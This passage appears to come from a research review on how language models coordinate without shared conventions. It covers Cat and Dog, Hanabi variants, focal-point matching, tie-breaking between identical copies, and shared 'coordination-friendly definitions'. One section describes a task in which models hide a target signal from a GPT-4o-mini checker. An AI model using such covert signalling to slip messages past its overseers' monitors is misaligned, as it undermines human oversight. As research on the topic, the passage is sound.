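The rules also make such a misunderstanding very damaging, because teams have only one life and score zero if they lose it, so one misread hint wipes out the whole score. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, teams had three lives and kept their points, so the same mistake would have lost them one life and perhaps a few points later. This difference could account for part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies, even if their models misunderstand hints equally often.

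Hanabi hints are useful even when players take them only literally, but the light in Cat and Dog has no literal meaning, so players can signal with it only if they share a code. Language models can therefore do reasonably well in full Hanabi and still fail badly in Cat and Dog.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Some smaller models handled Cat and Dog better than much larger ones. Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) and OLMo-3-32B-Think (32 billion) nearly always removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they usually stopped when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has roughly a trillion parameters and is much stronger at mathematics and coding, but as Alice it turned the light on for both animals.

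However, this doesn't mean that small models are generally better partners. Ministral-14B is about the same size as Qwen3-14B, but it turned the light on for both animals, as the far larger Qwen model did. In the reduced version of Hanabi, smaller models scored lower than larger ones. Cat and Dog rewards one cautious decision, whereas Hanabi also requires players to keep track of cards and plan ahead.

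A cautious model also secures the safe payoff of 5 only when it plays Alice. If Qwen3-14B plays Bob with a partner who signals, it stops and the pair earns 0.5, which avoids a loss but is far below 5.

The researchers next varied *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in Cat and Dog with low effort, 0.97 with medium effort and 0.86 with high effort. Longer reasoning made the model more likely to invent a convention and assume its partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues describe a similar decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of about 1 point and show no reliable trend.

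The paper labels these as cross-play scores, but they probably come from games between copies of one model, since Grok's medium-effort result is identical to its self-play score.

Three newer models showed the opposite pattern. The table gives the share of answers in which each chose to remove the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
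| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal. Grok 4.5 improved mainly between low and medium effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed. Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so in about 75% of cases.

These percentages measure how often a model takes the safe option, not how many points it earns. GPT-5.6 Sol could still do well if it always used the same code and its partner happened to share it. With high effort, it would average about 9.5 points with a partner that always read the light correctly, but only about 0.6 with one that guessed at random. The paper reports no game scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so we don't know how risky their signals were in practice.

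Some reasoning seems necessary, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think both made much worse choices with it switched off. But more reasoning can make a model cooperate better or worse, depending on whether it leads the model to question its code or to find new reasons to trust it.

### What goes wrong in the models' reasoning

In an earlier abstract, Hayler and colleagues attributed the failures to poor understanding of the coordination problem and poor reasoning about the partner's behaviour. They add in their later paper that the experiments can't separate these causes. A model may fail to detect that the players share no convention, or it may detect this but wrongly predict how its partner will interpret the signal.

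The game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 contains both kinds of mistake. GPT-5.2 did not question its code, while Gemini recognised that the choice was arbitrary but still expected the signal to work. Models were also very reluctant to give up 5 points to remove the wall. A model could therefore understand the problem, estimate its partner's behaviour correctly and still take a bad gamble to avoid a certain loss.

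The researchers could separate these explanations by asking Alice, before she moves, how likely her partner is to read the light as she intends. If she says 95%, she is overconfident about the convention, but if she says 50% and signals anyway, her estimate is sensible and her decision is poor. They could also vary the number of points deducted for removing the wall. With a deduction of c points, signalling is worthwhile only if p exceeds 1 − c/20, so a model that understands the problem should become more willing to signal as c rises.

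The models' written explanations are useful clues, but they may not describe what caused a choice. For three models whose inner reasoning is available, Hayler and colleagues found that this reasoning closely matched the explanations given with the moves, which they take as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But the same model produced both texts, so their agreement doesn't prove that either one determined the move.

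Weak theory of mind can't be the whole explanation, because text agents from different models did well in Hint-Guess. Each card in this game has a number and a letter. One player sees which card in the partner's hand is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the partner has to work out that a more obvious hint would have pointed to another card.

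Mixed pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast won all 48 games in each of three test situations and 92% of the 48 games in the hardest one. So different models can often infer what a partner means when one interpretation is clearly more sensible than the others.

Their few failures came from overcomplicating the hints. Grok once held an exact copy of the target card and showed it, but GPT-5.4 guessed wrong because it had worked out an elaborate code in which that card stood for a different one. Code agents made this kind of mistake far more often and did badly in Hint-Guess overall.

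Hayler and colleagues argue that success in their nine games is necessary, though not sufficient, for reliable real-world cooperation. Their claim holds for partners who have to act at once without talking, such as two cars at a narrow passage. It is less convincing for agents that can exchange messages, since a pair that fails at Cat and Dog could agree on a code in one sentence. In the four-model test, a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led every pair to remove the wall, so the models could make the safe choice once the prompt drew attention to the problem.

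## Matching choices and signals without conversation

In Cat and Dog, the two codes for the light are equally good, and neither stands out enough for different models to agree on it. In many other choices, one option may stand out as the first, the largest or the most famous, and two players who can't talk may both choose it for that reason. Game theorists call an option that stands out to both players a *focal point*.

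*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Two players who choose at random match 1% of the time. People often choose 1, 50 or 100, and two people who choose at random among those three match a third of the time. These numbers lie at the ends and in the middle of the range, but the payoffs don't favour them.

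### Matching answers from a list

To see what stands out to language models, Aharon and colleagues used two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Each question has three versions. In "pick", players choose any option. In "guess", they try to name the option a partner chose, and in "coordinate", both partners try to choose the same one.

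The models never actually played together. The researchers asked each question 90 times, in three different option orders, and calculated how often two randomly drawn answers would agree. This is a fair substitute for a real game, because players who choose once without communicating can't influence each other. If m_j of the n answers name option j, the chance of agreement is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1).

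The researchers multiply this by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. The table gives averages for people, three Llama models and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Questions | Version | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
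| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When people pick an answer without being asked to coordinate, they follow their own tastes and agree only slightly more often than chance. Asking them to coordinate raises their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but the same request raises the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. The models seem to agree mainly because they tend to give the same answers anyway, and much less because they reason about what a partner would choose.

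The comparison with people is less clear for Nottingham than for Amsterdam. Aharon and colleagues write that people still do better than models on Nottingham's "guess" and "coordinate" versions, even when all the models come from one family. But in their table of averages, people outscore only the Qwen models, and only in "coordinate", by 0.04.

People and models differ on individual questions. When people try to match a partner, they overwhelmingly choose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People also agree strongly on "win money", but the models often choose "win chocolate". Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly name 2000, while many models choose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

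Models that match each other may therefore match people badly. Pooling people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lowered agreement on the "coordinate" questions by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

More reasoning didn't reliably help GPT-oss-120B match. Its longer explanations often ended with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option. That rule works if both players see the list in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled it.

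### Models from the same family

In their main comparison, Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Agreement scores were substantially higher when they calculated them within a single family. They attribute the increase to less varied answers.

Part of this increase follows from arithmetic. For a signal with two readings, a mixed pair's rate of agreement fell short of the midpoint by (p − q)². If model A chooses option k with probability p_k and model B with probability q_k, the same calculation for any number of options gives a shortfall of

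½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²,

which is never negative. In a pure matching game, a mixed pair can equal the midpoint of the two self-play scores but can't beat it. For the same reason, sorting a pool of answers into families can't lower the average agreement, provided that each family counts in proportion to its size. Only the size of the increase tells us how different the families are. The published comparison probably understates that difference, because about a third of the pairs drawn from an equal mix of these seven models come from the same family anyway.

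Even in a matching game, a model's best partner may be a different model. If A chooses Saturday night 60% of the time and Sunday night 40%, two copies of A match 52% of the time. A partner that always chooses Saturday night matches A 60% of the time.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) also compared same-family groups with mixed ones, using a four-player Stag Hunt. In this game, cooperating earns the largest reward if the others cooperate too, but a safe action guarantees a smaller one. Without messages, groups of four different models cooperated 0% of the time, compared with 52.2% for groups of two same-family pairs.

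This is weaker support for the family effect than it looks. A cooperation rate of 0% means that all four players chose the safe action every time, so they matched each other perfectly on the less rewarding option. The same-family groups were more willing to take the risk, and their payoffs varied widely as a result. This was also a pilot study, and the two kinds of group contained different combinations of models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to family resemblance.

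### Pointing to one of two words

Choosing from a list requires only a shared preference. In a signalling task, the receiver also has to work out what the sender meant. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave a sender two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", and told it which was the target. The sender wrote a description of each word. A separate receiver read both descriptions and named the word it thought was the target.

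Each pair of words appeared twice, with the target switched the second time, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver that guesses at random succeeds with 25% of pairs, and one that always names the first word succeeds with none, so a fixed habit can't be mistaken for communication.

Seven models each played with copies of themselves on 300 pairs of near-synonyms, abstract words and concrete words. Senders could write anything in one condition, including "this is the target", but in the other they had to avoid any signal an outsider would recognise. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the descriptions, and any game it flagged counted as a failure.

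| Model, paired with its own copy | Open signals allowed | Open signals forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.3% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% | 4.7% |

High scores in the first condition are unsurprising because the sender can state the answer. In the second, the two copies need similar ideas about which hint the other will notice, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this almost every time. The kind of word made little difference for most models.

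Some failures came from cut-off output rather than misread signals. DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept reconsidering how to hide its signal until it reached the output limit, so the receiver never got complete descriptions. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where two players each name a word every round until they name the same one. In that game, 35.7% of recorded moves were errors caused by cut-off answers.

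Shirnin and Kudelya then paired three of the models with each other, again with open signals forbidden. They used 30 pairs of words.

| Sender | Receiver: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Receiver: gpt-oss-120b | Receiver: Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The drop from 100% to an average of 62% for the mixed pairings overstates how much an unfamiliar partner hurts performance. The researchers selected the 30 word pairs because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies, so the 100% same-model scores are a result of the selection. On the full set of 300 word pairs, the same three models averaged 56% with their own copies.

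That 56% isn't a fair baseline for the mixed pairings either, since the full set includes many word pairs the models had found difficult. A fair test would choose the words without looking at earlier results and run all nine pairings on them. Some of the loss is probably real, because all three models had sent and read a workable signal for each of these 30 pairs, yet gpt-oss-120b correctly read Qwen's signals for only 12 of them. But all six mixed scores are above the 25% expected from guessing, so there is some overlap in what the models treat as a noticeable hint.

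The sender matters as well as the receiver. Other models averaged 75% with signals from gpt-oss-120b, the highest for any sender, and 50% with signals from Qwen, the lowest. In Shirnin and Kudelya's table, gpt-oss-120b averages 55% as a receiver of other models' signals and Qwen 60%, although they call Qwen the weakest receiver. With 30 pairs of words, differences of this size are unreliable. Even the difference between 70% when Gemini sends to gpt-oss-120b and 83% when gpt-oss-120b sends to Gemini is only four pairs.

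### When copies must choose differently

Similar habits help two players make the same choice but hinder them when they must choose differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations by pairing each of 13 models with a copy of itself in single-round games. Each copy was told the payoffs and that its partner was the same model, and gave a probability for each action.

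The researchers compared each result with a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. On their scale, the chosen equilibrium scores 0, the best possible joint result scores 1 and the worst scores −1. In a simplified game with two options, where both players earn a point if they succeed and nothing otherwise, the equilibrium is to choose at random. A pair that succeeds with probability P then scores 2P − 1, whether success means matching or choosing differently.

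Most models gained from playing with a copy when both players benefited from making the same choice. For example, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Stag Hunt. In *anti-coordination* games, where the players must choose different actions, it scored below −0.5. In the simplified game, a score of −0.5 would mean that the copies chose differently only a quarter of the time, half as often as two players choosing at random. Several other open models did equally badly.

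Sinishaw and colleagues explain this as a tie-breaking problem, like the deadlock between agents with equal reasoning depths in Mu and colleagues' work. If two identical robots must take different doors and one chooses the left, the other probably will too. Knowing that they are identical doesn't help, because a robot that decides to switch can expect its partner to switch as well.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that two players who choose independently from K options with the same probabilities p_k will choose differently with probability 1 − Σp_k². This is highest when all options are equally likely, at 1 − 1/K, so identical players with two options can choose differently at most half the time.

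The two commercial models in Sinishaw and colleagues' study did much better than the open ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the anti-coordination games, which is hard to explain if both copies received the same information. The researchers ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the models may have used the player number or some difference in the payoffs to break the tie. But the researchers assume in their discussion that no player number was available, so the cause of the high scores remains unclear.

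Yuan and colleagues tested the tie-breaking problem more directly. Two copies of a Qwen model had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls, and chose at the same time without exchanging messages. In one version of the game, they collected a target only if exactly one of them chose it, and in the other, only if both did. When the copies had identical prompts and settings that made their answers as repeatable as possible, they completed 0.7% of the games that required different choices and 100% of those that required the same choice.

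In the first version, making the answers more random raised the success rate to at most 12.7%. Two players choosing uniformly among the remaining targets would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, so the copies failed because they still favoured the same targets. Calling one copy "A0" and the other "A1" raised success to 92.7% even with the most repeatable answers, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. The labels worked because the prompt also told the copies to divide the targets by role. With an ordinary prompt and the same repeatable answers, labelled copies completed none of the coloured-ball games.

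Some games have a built-in tie-breaker. In the Bargaining Table, which Aharon and colleagues also used, two players have squares on a board and must separately decide who gets each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, but if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B and recorded human players together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. The model did well with human partners here, even though its answers to the multiple-choice questions often differed from theirs.

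Without such a tie-breaker, a different model can be a better partner than a copy. Suppose model A chooses the left door 90% of the time and model B chooses it 10% of the time. Two copies of either model choose the same door in 82% of games, while A and B do so in only 18%. Copies are therefore better partners if the players need to meet, but A and B are a much better pair if they need to separate. Replacing a copy with another model helps only if the two tend to choose different doors, and two models from different companies may still both usually choose the left one.

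## The effect of prompts and shared instructions

Changing the prompt can change how a pair plays, even when the models stay the same. In full Hanabi, moving from the Watson prompt to the Sherlock prompt raised one model's score by 4.4 points and lowered another's by 4.1, but the Sherlock prompt also contained more information. Hayler and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in the game Cat and Dog by changing the text but not the payoffs. In this game, Alice can either signal an animal to Bob with a light or remove a wall for a safe 5 points.

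### New labels and a new language

In one version, the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light". In another, they translated the whole description into German. They prompted each model 100 times from the same position and counted its choices. A player who reasons from the payoffs should choose the same way in all three versions.

The models' choices changed between versions, but not all in the same direction. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were colours, perhaps because neither colour is as obvious a default as a lit lamp. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, the two smaller models that nearly always removed the wall in the original game, did so less often, so their original success depended partly on the game's wording. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game at once, which earns 1 point instead of 5, especially when the text was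 in German. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini made poor choices in every version.

Translation is a particular problem for players that rely on alphabetical order. With coloured lights, an English program that sorts both lists pairs blue with cat and red with dog. In German, *blau* still comes before *rot*, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so the same rule pairs blue with dog. Two programs that used this rule in different languages would lose 10 points each time.

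With "on" and "off", the result depends on which German word the translator uses for "on". Alphabetically, English "off" comes before "on", while German *an* (on) comes before *aus* (off), so both lists reverse and the code stays the same. If the translator uses *ein* for "on", the code flips. Hayler and colleagues point out that two agents might well read the same website in different languages, but they tested each model in one language at a time, so they didn't measure how much a mixed-language pair would lose.

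Wording also matters in games where the players' interests conflict. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that, under identical rules and payoffs, always defecting was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. The order of the languages was similar for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, and the paper concludes that language matters more than the model. But a similar order doesn't show that language has the larger effect, only that it affects the models in similar ways. The models also differed, with GPT-4o always defecting in 10.2% of cases and another model in 19.7%. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that even changing the scale of the payoffs, which makes no difference in standard game theory, altered how often models cooperated.

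### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Models often defended their code in Cat and Dog as the natural one. If a model has a stable idea of what is natural, it should score 10 with a copy of itself, because both would choose the same code. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling each player that its partner was an identical instance of the same model in a different role.

The instruction made play worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the other cases, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95%. When playing Bob, they guessed more often instead of stopping.

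Bob learns nothing from a light that is on for both animals, so we would expect two copies of GPT-5.2 to average only about 0.25 points with this instruction, compared with the 4.50 they scored without it.

The information was true and could have been useful. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the rule "on means cat", so two copies of it could signal safely if each knew its partner was a copy. GPT-5.2 had no consistent rule, and it could have discovered this by considering what it would have done if it had seen the other animal.

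Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that similar information had almost no effect. They gave 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models and 301 people. Some prompts asked for any valid answer, while others offered a reward for matching a partner's answer or for differing from it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

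| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

In this task, the goal in the prompt and the choice of partner affected agreement about equally. Asking two different models to match raised their agreement by 16 percentage points, and replacing one of them with a copy of the other raised it by another 19.

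These prompts described the partner only as "another LLM". When Ballestero and colleagues called it an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 points in the matching task and fell by 2.0 in the other, and both changes could easily be due to chance. Models that don't reason at length before answering did benefit when they had to differ. One likely reason the results differ from those in Cat and Dog is that naming a city involves no safe option, so a model that becomes overconfident about its copy has nothing to give up. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 gave up a guaranteed 5 points.

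The effect of such information also varies in games with conflicting interests. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched sharply to full cooperation as the score rose, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), when models were told they were playing against themselves, most defected more if the prompt favoured the common good but cooperated more if it favoured personal gain.

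### When meaning helps and when it misleads

Labels can also solve a coordination problem that the payoffs alone don't. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, which Hayler and colleagues call Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a method that ignores labels has no basis for choosing between the codes, so it takes the safe 8 points. Programs from different models did better because most of them used the alphabetical code, in which move A means card 1 and move C means card 2. One GPT-5.2 program always made the safe move when it went first but could read this code when it went second, so it could work with both cautious partners and partners that signalled.

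In the original Tiny Hanabi, the same habit lowers scores. The payoffs favour the opposite code, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, because a first player who holds card 2 and plays C scores zero whenever the partner holds card 1. One GPT-5.2 program used this code. A Claude Opus 4.5 program used "A for 1, B for 2" as a natural convention, which would average only 9 points even if the partner followed it. Programs from different models averaged 6.48 points, less than the safe score.

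Hayler and colleagues built the *Semantic Selection Game* to study this conflict. Two players must choose the same lever. One lever stands out because it pays 1.01 points, and another because it is labelled with a big red arrow. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, only one lever stood out.

If the marked lever is worth 1 point and the higher-scoring lever is worth 1.01, a player should choose the higher-scoring one whenever the partner is more than about 49.8% likely to do so. The extra hundredth of a point makes almost no difference, so the best choice depends on which cue the partner will follow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher-scoring lever, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one marked by the arrow in all six runs, and the other models switched between the two, so cross-play scores were low.

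In a related game, Alice learns which of four columns is active and chooses a row from A to D, and Bob then chooses a column. An alphabetical code, which matches A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4, earns 1 point. Another code, which matches A with 3, B with 1, C with 4 and D with 2, earns 1.01. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they miss every time, because no row stands for the same column in both codes. Claude chose the alphabetical code in three of six runs, so even two of its own programs might fail together.

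Text agents did as well as human players in Hint-Guess, where the cards themselves show how a hint relates to its target. The human players won 75% of games on average in an earlier study.

The programs mostly did not use these similarities. One program, written by GPT-5.4, sorted both players' cards, removed duplicates and used a card's position in one list to point to a position in the other.

Payoffs can also give an action its meaning. In another test, Alice sees whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline, then decides whether to jump. Jumping makes sense only if the lever would release the trampoline, so Bob can safely pull it when he sees her jump. Two common reinforcement-learning methods usually settled on never jumping, but language models given the rules reliably wrote programs that found the solution.

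### Coordination-friendly definitions

Developers can't foresee every label or language their agents will meet, but they could all give their agents the same general advice. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a *coordination-friendly definition*. It has the same role as a shared learning method for trained agents, since developers agree on it before they know which games their agents will face.

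The hand-written version rules out any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To identify one, the agent checks whether an equivalent signalling code could replace its own, and whether two similar players could swap the roles it has assigned them. It includes a note that most actions rely on some convention, so the agent must judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential. In Cat and Dog, removing the wall passes this test, but using the light fails because "on means dog" would work just as well as "on means cat".

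With this shared text in the prompt, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Without it, the mixed pairs had averaged 2.9. The text also raised GPT-5 mini's score at high reasoning effort from 0.86 to 4.92, preventing the drop that longer reasoning had caused.

Examples of good play were less reliable. The researchers gave the same four models sample games from Ad-Hoc Conventions, Tiny Hanabi Fixed and Brittle Bridge. The mixed pairs averaged 4.8 in Cat and Dog, close to the safe score, but some still gambled on the light, and one pair averaged −1. Two copies of DeepSeek also averaged −1. Each pairing played only five games, so the average is uncertain, but the failures show that the models didn't always apply the principle from the examples to a new game.

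The next table shows how the hand-written definition affected text agents in self-play. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

| Game | Grok: failure rate | Grok: average score | GPT-5.2: failure rate | GPT-5.2: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
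| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.6 → −5.9 | 2% → 2% | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
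| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 |

The averages are less favourable than the failure rates. GPT-5.2's average rose in only three games, each time by about one standard error or less, and fell heavily in both versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions. Grok's failure rate in Brittle Bridge, however, is misleading. It more than doubled because the players kept waiting for each other, but the average improved greatly because the bridge stopped collapsing.

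Programs benefited much less. When programs from different models played together, the definition raised their average in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46. It also led them to choose the lever that pays 1.01 in the Semantic Selection Game, although the text doesn't mention payoffs. But it lowered scores where the programs had already shared a useful habit. The average fell from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, and from 0.93 to 0.73 in the Matrix Game. Changes in most of the other games were small compared with the uncertainty.

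Hayler and colleagues attribute the weak effect to programs that followed the definition but didn't handle unusual situations. Another possible reason is that the definition added little new information, since the standard prompt for programs already included warnings about incompatible conventions and arbitrary ways of dividing roles.

### Searching for a better text

The researchers also used an automatic search to find a definition. GPT-5.4 wrote five short candidates, and the search then ran for 20 rounds to improve them.

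The search scored each candidate definition using 15 programs that Grok 4.1 Fast had written for a game without seeing any definition. A language-model critic checked each program against the candidate and could revise it up to four times. The critic judged the code for each role separately because it would later be paired with another program's code for the other role. All 15 revised programs then played each other, and their average cross-play score became the candidate's score. The search used only two games, Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge.

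Each round began with a candidate text that no other candidate beat in one game without doing worse in the other. GPT-5.4 usually added, removed or reworded a sentence, but sometimes wrote a new text from scratch. The search then compared the new text with the original in a smaller test of one game, using the same ten starting programs for each. If the new text did better, it went on to the full test in both games. At the end, the search put the two games' scores on a common scale and kept the candidate with the highest average.

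Showing GPT-5.4 examples of failed games didn't help, because its suggestions became too specific or too similar. Asking for several very different proposals and picking one at random worked better.

The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It recommends actions that remain reasonable under several plausible interpretations and advises against those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The hand-written text instead tells the agent to consider whether a convention is arbitrary, not what happens if the partner interprets it differently.

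In self-play, Grok 4.1 Fast did better as a text agent with the new definition than with the hand-written one, even though the search had used only programs. Programs from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok made modest gains when they played each other, but none when they played only with programs from the same model. Neither definition improved the text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi, where players disagree about how much to infer from hints that already have a literal meaning. Advice to avoid arbitrary codes may not settle that disagreement.

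Automatic search also outperformed general principles in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). Over ten runs each, agents averaged 0.556 on the study's main measure with evolved rules, 0.332 with rules a language model wrote in one attempt, and 0.249 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. According to the paper, the evolved rules made agents predictable, so they needed fewer messages. However, those rules were specific to the task, while Hayler and colleagues want advice that also works in previously unseen games.

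### When caution costs too much

Ad-Hoc Conventions shows a serious weakness in the hand-written definition. When the prompt included the definition, both models took the safe option in all ten rounds.

Any code is arbitrary in the first round, but not once both players have seen it in use. If Alice shows a square and Bob then learns that the correct lever was blue, both have seen an example of "square means blue" and none of the opposite code. A player who keeps asking whether another code could have worked will never use that example to settle on a code.

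Players can learn a code without losing many points. In the version with scrambled signals, one Gemini program had Alice signal in the first round while Bob stopped for 0.5 points and noted the correct lever. If Alice kept her code, Bob could then guess correctly in the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5 points. The pair gives up 4.5 points in the first round to gain 5 in each later round.

Hayler and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call *under-coordination*. They reply that off-belief learning would have the same weakness, because it treats a partner's past moves as random and so ignores any code that has emerged. They also think too much caution is better than relying on fragile codes that can fail disastrously, and say the right balance is an open problem.

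Their preference makes sense in Cat and Dog, where a misread signal loses 10 points and the players get no second chance. It is much less convincing in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where Grok gave up nearly 46 points per game to avoid a 4% failure rate. But that result comes from self-play, and programs from different models averaged only about half the safe score in the same game. Researchers would need to test text agents from different models in the repeated game to settle how much caution is worthwhile.

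### Would separate developers adopt one text?

Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers could agree on a shared definition. They keep the definition short so that it fits into almost any scaffold, and compare it to the "constitutions" that some developers already use to guide a model's behaviour. They also suggest training models to follow it, so that developers wouldn't need to include it in every prompt.

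Developers who can agree on a text could also agree on specific conventions, such as "on means cat". These would work better for situations the developers know in advance. For example, a rule that the player moving right goes first would solve Narrow Tunnel, much as traffic rules settle who gives way. A general definition is useful for situations nobody has listed.

Developers have mixed incentives to make their agents follow the definition. In Cat and Dog, an Alice who follows it earns 5 points with any sensible Bob, so one company could benefit before others adopted it. But a company whose agents mostly work with copies of themselves would lose points in games like Ad-Hoc Conventions, where those copies already cooperate well.

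Models may apply the same text differently, even if everyone adopts it. In Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, all of Gemini's and DeepSeek's programs dropped the alphabetical code and scored the safe 8 when paired with themselves. Grok's and Claude's programs averaged 9.67, so most of them kept the code. The models had read the same definition but disagreed about whether this code was arbitrary. Their programs did worse together than they had without any definition.

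## Pairs of models that may talk freely

Two models that exchange messages can agree on a shared rule themselves, whereas developers have to supply any such rule before the game starts if players can't talk. *The Collaboration Gap* tested how well 32 models do this in mazes. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 32 different tasks.

### Half a maze each

The mazes in the main experiment are 6×6 grids, about 30% wall, with solutions of seven to nine steps on average. Each model receives a copy drawn in text symbols, with question marks hiding about half the cells. Together, the two copies show the whole maze. The models move one cell at a time, and a move counts only when both agree to it. They have 50 turns and must write a set word when they reach the goal. The prompt contains no other instructions on how to communicate, so one model might use coordinates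 while the other writes "down" and "left".

The prompt also tells the models that the game is timed and that they should hurry. This may discourage long opening messages, which help most.

To grade a conversation, gpt-4.1 reads the transcript and lists the moves that both models agreed on. A program then checks the route against the real maze under many possible coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable reading. If the shortest route from start to goal has a steps, and the pair's last valid position is b steps from the goal, the score is

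(a − b) / a.

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up further from the goal than it started.

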